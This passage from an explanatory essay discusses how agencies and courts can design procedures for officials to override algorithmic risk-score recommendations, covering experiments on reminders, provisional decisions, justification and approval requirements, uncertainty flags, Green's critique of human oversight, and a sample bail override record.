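|---|---|---|
| Enters a different recommendation | Yes, with a written reason for the court | Yes |
| Describes aggravating or mitigating facts in the report | Yes, but not as an override | No |
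| Changes an answer until the score moves | Only the final answer | No |

The third method is the hardest for anyone else to correct. When an officer reports disagreeing with the tool, the judge can ask why and the defence lawyer can respond. If the officer instead records a part-time job as unemployment, the judge sees an ordinary score and a recommendation that appears to follow from it. A stricter limit on formal overrides could push more officers towards that method, which would make compliance look better in the state's figures.

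## Override procedures and the evidence for them

An agency can change what its officials see, when they see it and what they have to write. A good procedure would make it easy for an official to override a recommendation because of a verified hospital stay, and harder to override one because they dislike the defendant's manner. Most tests of such procedures have used short tasks outside government, so their results are only a rough guide to what would work in a court or welfare office.

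### Naming the omitted facts

The easiest procedure to adopt is to list, beside the score, the relevant facts that the tool does not use. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) cites interviews in which child abuse hotline workers said they were unsure what information their tool had and wanted the screen to make this clearer.

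In their own experiment, 664 people predicted house prices with help from a model that lacked some of the facts participants saw. They practised on 12 houses, learning the real price after each, and then predicted 12 more without feedback. Reminders about the missing facts did not make people more accurate. With or without reminders, people who had the model's help did better than the model alone.

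Learning during practice that the model had gaps made later predictions worse among people with little experience of browsing for homes. Reminders beside each house that named the missing facts reduced this harm. A general warning in a training course may therefore unsettle new staff without helping them, whereas a judge who reads "this score does not consider the reason for a missed hearing" knows what to ask about. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* found a clearer benefit from listing the tool's inputs, though the predictions were about product demand rather than people.

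### Deciding before seeing the score

An official can also read the file and record a provisional decision before the software reveals the score. Green lists this among the more promising ideas. According to *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), the main experiment, by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), found that the procedure reduces overreliance but that people prefer and trust designs without it. An agency might therefore have to impose it on reluctant staff.

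The provisional decision is also useful evidence of whether the recommendation influenced the official. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) explains that when researchers collect only a final choice, they cannot tell whether someone who agreed with the AI was influenced by it. A court reviewing a file marked "agreed with score" has the same difficulty.

Deciding first does not remove the tool's influence. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an estimate, saw an AI's advice and then made a final estimate. The researchers measured how far each expert moved:

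weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The average was 0.51, so the experts typically moved about halfway towards the advice, and they moved further under time pressure. Moving halfway is sensible if the advice is as good as the expert's own estimate. But a judge who has verified the hospital stays should not move halfway back towards a score that doesn't account for them.

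Asking a different question may avoid this. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information that only they have, instead of asking for a fresh forecast. The paper proves, in a simplified model, that this gives more accurate predictions when human judgement contains random error. A judge with no extra information can answer "zero," whereas a fresh forecast from that judge would differ from the tool's only because of error. A court can combine the two procedures by having the judge write down a provisional decision and any unusual facts before seeing the score, then adjust the tool's estimate only for those facts. This takes a few extra minutes per case, which a court with five-minute hearings may not have.

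### Reasons and approval

If officials must give equally detailed reasons for agreeing and disagreeing with a recommendation, both take the same effort, and the record shows what the official considered in every case. But an official with 60 cases a day who spends one minute explaining each agreement loses nearly an hour, and may soon paste the same sentence every time.

Requiring reasons for only a sample of agreements would save time but do little to balance the effort of agreeing and overriding. In the earlier example, an official who valued a right decision at 10 points and the effort of writing at 4 would override only when more than 70 percent sure that the tool was wrong. If the agency also required reasons for a random tenth of agreements, the expected effort of agreeing would be 0.4 points, and the official would still need to be more than 68 percent sure. Requiring short reasons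 for every decision would reduce the imbalance more than requiring long reasons for a few.

To test whether requiring written justifications improves officials' decisions, an agency such as a welfare office could copy the design of *Think Before You Accept* (2026), an experiment on AI writing suggestions. Its main comparison randomly assigned 129 students either to accept or reject each of eight suggestions, or to do the same and briefly justify each choice in writing. The agency would have to measure whether its decisions improved, since a change in the number of overrides could be good or bad.

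Requiring a supervisor's approval makes overrides more accurate on average only if supervisors approve a larger share of the good ones than of the bad ones. Suppose officials propose 100 overrides, of which 40 would correct an error and 60 would create one. A supervisor who approves 80 percent of the good ones and half of the bad ones lets through 32 corrections and 30 new errors, so the overrides now correct slightly more errors than they create. A supervisor who approves the same share of both reduces the number of overrides but not the proportion that are wrong.

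Green lists written justification and supervisor approval among practices that agencies already use but researchers still need to evaluate. In the federal probation records, a supervisor had to approve every override, yet the approved overrides made risk levels less accurate. The records leave out the proposed overrides that supervisors refused, so the results might have been worse without the approval requirement. Approval also takes two people's time, and a supervisor who fears blame may approve every upward override and question every downward one.

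### Learning from past overrides

A bail court can tell a judge how many people missed a hearing after a downward override, but not how many of the people jailed would have returned to court. Without a formal report, the judge may hear only about the releases that ended badly. A fair report would also include the people who returned, and would compare the judge's rate of missed hearings with the rate the tool predicted for the same people. Even that report would omit the mistake of jailing people who would have returned, so judges could become harsher to improve their figures.

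Designers can use override logs to find faults in a tool that no single judge would notice. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) offers a way to analyze them. If recorded facts predict the experts' decisions almost perfectly for some group of cases, the experts are not relying on unrecorded facts there, and designers can use that consistency to improve the tool. For example, if judges release 97 of every 100 defendants whose missed hearings all concerned parking fines, designers could add the type of case to the tool's inputs. If judges release 60 and jail 40 of 100 people with identical records, they may be using information the database lacks, or they may disagree with one another.

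Officials can be consistent and still judge badly, because they can share a prejudice. Green therefore recommends checking override records for racial disparities. Override logs also don't include cases where officials quietly alter an answer until the score changes, as some did in Virginia.

If officials override a tool often and for good reason, the agency should revise or withdraw it. Deciding beforehand what triggers a review would help, because managers can otherwise explain away each bad result. For example, the agency could review a tool if fewer than a third of the people released against its recommendation missed court.

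### Changing the advice itself

An agency can also change what the tool recommends, and when. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model an official who pays an extra personal cost for a mistake made against the tool's advice. If D is the harm of a needless detention and R the harm of a wrong release, the judge should jail anyone whose chance of missing court exceeds D/(D + R). When the tool recommends detention, the extra cost Δ of a wrong release lowers that threshold to

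D/(D + R + Δ)

With D at 1 and R at 3, the threshold is 25 percent. If Δ is 1, the threshold falls to 20 percent. A judge who puts a defendant's chance at 22 percent then jails him only because the tool recommended it. McLaughlin and Spiess propose recommending detention less often, letting the tool return "don't know," or withholding uninformative scores in borderline cases. Withholding a score discards information but lets the judge use private information without fear of contradicting the tool. This result is theoretical and depends on judges fearing blame in this particular way.

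The same researchers tested related designs on 1,083 people in the hiring experiment described earlier. Participants knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm had only the applicant's personality type. All the engineers were good hires, as were 60 percent of the sales applicants and 40 percent of the communications applicants. The "predictive" algorithm gave the best advice for each personality type overall. The "complementary" algorithm excluded engineers, on the assumption that people would hire them anyway, and gave the best advice for everyone else. Two other versions gave no advice for some personality types, where people might do better on their own.

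| Algorithm | Correct decisions | Decisions against the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | – |
| Predictive | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Complementary | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| Predictive, with some advice withheld | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Complementary, with some advice withheld | 80.1% | 28.2% |

The two main algorithms differed only over personality type E. Most type E applicants were good, but only because of the engineers among them, so the complementary algorithm advised against hiring anyone of that type. Following it blindly would have been right in 72 percent of cases, compared with 76 percent for the predictive algorithm. The complementary algorithm still worked better because people overrode it for engineers. An agency that adopted such a tool and then discouraged overrides would therefore make its decisions worse.

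The design also requires officials to understand the tool. Of the 961 people who received advice, 376 got at least one question about their algorithm wrong, and among those 376 the differences between algorithms were mostly too noisy to be significant. The version that should have worked best for a perfectly rational person did no better than the simpler complementary one, and McLaughlin and Spiess attribute this partly to the first version's complexity. Real agencies would also have to find out what their officials do well, whereas the researchers had built those strengths into the game.

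Some designs give no recommendation. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports an experiment with 290 people that compared recommendations with one such design, an interface built around weighing hypotheses. Performance was identical, but recommendations led people to accept weaker evidence and changed which errors they made. Experts were as susceptible as novices. An agency that checked only overall accuracy would have missed this change, which could matter a great deal if it meant more needless detentions.

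*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) considers a tool that points out a few facts in a file to an official. The tool's designer may not know what else the official knows. The paper proves that if the official weighs evidence perfectly, the designer can get the best worst-case result by choosing the facts that would be most useful to someone with no other information. Real officials weigh evidence less well, so this is a starting point for design rather than a guarantee.

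### When the tool is unsure

Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, compare two ways of handling a doubtful prediction. With selective abstention, the software withholds it and the official decides alone. With selective friction, the official sees it with a yellow flag. Both designs measure uncertainty by entropy. If p is the predicted chance of an outcome,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

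Entropy is 0 when p is 0 or 100 percent and peaks at 1 when p is 50 percent. A cut-off of 0.9 would flag every prediction between about 32 and 68 percent. This suits a tool that changes its recommendation at 50 percent. But in a court that jails people above 30 percent, it would miss a defendant at 30 percent, the closest possible case, and flag one at 50 percent, who is well above the court's threshold.

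Sargeant and colleagues are mainly concerned with discrimination. Predictions are often less certain for groups with little data, so abstention could leave officials to decide cases from those groups unaided, while other people get assisted decisions. Sargeant and colleagues argue that both abstention and friction risk unlawful discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010, but that friction is easier to defend because the official still has the prediction. They analyse hypothetical lending and reoffending tools, and are unsure whether flags improve decisions.

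In their fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues also found against withholding the AI's predictions. Their best policy automated the cases in which the AI was confident and gave people the uncertain ones with the prediction fully disclosed. McLaughlin and Spiess's argument for withholding recommendations is strongest where officials fear contradicting the tool, which is a greater risk for an elected judge than for someone checking facts online.

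### Limited adjustments and earned discretion

An agency can let officials adjust a forecast within limits. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly. An agency whose staff ignore its tool might therefore want to allow limited adjustments. But people who are willing to use a forecast may not be good at adjusting it.

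A limit on adjustments also treats strong and weak reasons alike. The two defendants discussed earlier each had a true 20 percent chance of missing court, and the court jailed anyone whose estimate was above 30 percent. The tool estimated 50 percent for the man with discharge papers and 20 percent for the man with an irritating manner. To keep both men out of jail, the limit would have to let the judge lower the first estimate by at least 20 points but not raise the second by more than 10. No single limit can do both. An agency could instead limit adjustments based on impressions and exempt those based on verified facts.

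A proposal that is harder to carry out is to give wider discretion to officials who have overridden well. The idea is attractive because judges differ in skill, but the bail records were too noisy to identify the successful minority reliably. An official who guesses, and has a 50 percent chance of being right each time, has about a 21 percent chance of being right in at least 15 of 25 overrides. In a court of 62 guessing judges, about 13 would reach that 60 percent mark by luck. Over 100 overrides, the chance of reaching 60 percent falls to about 3 percent, but many officials would need years to make that many, and the tool might change in the meantime.

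The record would also leave out upward overrides, and officials could protect their figures by overriding only in the safest cases. A defendant with good discharge papers might then be released because his judge had earned the power to do so, while another with the same papers had to wait for a supervisor. Judges already differ, but the court would be creating this difference itself. It would be fairer to give all judges more discretion in the kinds of case where human judgement has improved decisions, such as verified medical absences. Officials' records could still be used to decide who needs training or closer review.

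### Green's objection

Green doubts that better procedures address the main problem. He argues that if an agency distrusts a tool so much that it depends on frequent overrides, it should improve the tool or stop using it. He says human oversight gives the public "a false sense of security" and moves blame to frontline staff. After the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, Detroit's police chief blamed a "horrible investigation" rather than face recognition, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. In Green's view, the chief and the vendors were more responsible than the detective because they had chosen to deploy the system.

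He proposes that an agency justify a tool in writing before adopting it. He would ban some uses, such as predictive policing. For the rest, a tool should have a smaller role when the decision requires more individual discretion or the tool is less trustworthy. Bail decisions require much discretion, so even a well-tested tool would have a role only if research showed that it improved judges' decisions. The agency would test the tool and its oversight procedure together, first with members of the public and then with practitioners, and keep monitoring both after adoption.

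The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to publish a report on any surveillance technology and get the city council's approval before using it. State and federal agencies could publish proposals and answer public comments, as they do for new regulations.

Green says that an agency should alter or abandon a tool that ignores criteria essential to the decision. One reply is that this asks too much of a tool's inputs. Designers cannot list every fact that might matter, and they have good reasons to leave out some facts they could include, as the PSA's developers did with hospital stays. An approved tool will still be used in unusual cases, and someone must be able to depart from its recommendation. Green does not want to remove human oversight, so his scheme can allow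 this, but it still needs a good override procedure.

His pessimism about human oversight also looks too general, because child protection teams in the Colorado trial seem to have made better decisions when they had a score. But the trial also supports his demand for evidence, since nobody could have inferred its result from the bail studies.

The required evidence is hard to produce. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) observes that most trials randomise cases, so the same judge sees a score for some defendants and not for others. Because people tend to decide consistently, a judge may respond differently once every file has a score. Randomising judges instead of cases would help, but a small court has too few judges. Waiting for better evidence also does harm, because unaided judges would go on making their own mistakes. Public approval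 does little to protect defendants if voters are not much concerned about needless detention.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, suggest a check that would continue after an algorithm is adopted. They treat agencies and vendors as agents of the public who may use secrecy to serve themselves. If error rates differed greatly between groups, or if one kind of error were much more common than the other, there would be a presumption in favour of further disclosure, and the agency or vendor would have to explain the pattern. Error rates can be published without revealing trade secrets, but calculating them for bail requires an estimate of what jailed defendants would have done if released.

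### A completed override record

A record for the man with the discharge papers could be short. The figures are invented, as before.

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Provisional decision, before seeing the score | Release with reminders |
| Tool's output | A 50 percent chance of missing court; recommends detention above 30 percent |
| Does the tool suit the case? | Yes: he is an adult awaiting trial |
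| Fact | He was in hospital on the dates of both missed hearings |
| Source | Discharge papers from his lawyer; a clerk confirmed the dates with the hospital |
| Why the tool missed it | It counts missed hearings but has no input for illness; the court data are correct |
| Effect on the decision | The judge lowers the estimate to about 20 percent and releases him; because he could fall ill again, the court will also send reminders to his sister |
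| What the agency does | Files the case under "medical absence, verified," adds whether he attends, and reviews all such cases each year |

The agency can learn little about the override from whether this man attends his next hearing. Suppose it collects 200 such records and finds that 40 of the people released, or 20 percent, missed court. Chance could move that figure by about 6 points either way, which would still leave it well below the tool's figure of 50 percent. The agency could then ask the designers to stop counting verified hospital absences, or print a note beside the score. The reminders may explain part of the low rate, and that rate applies only to people whose papers a judge had checked and believed, so any new rule should keep both the reminders and the check.
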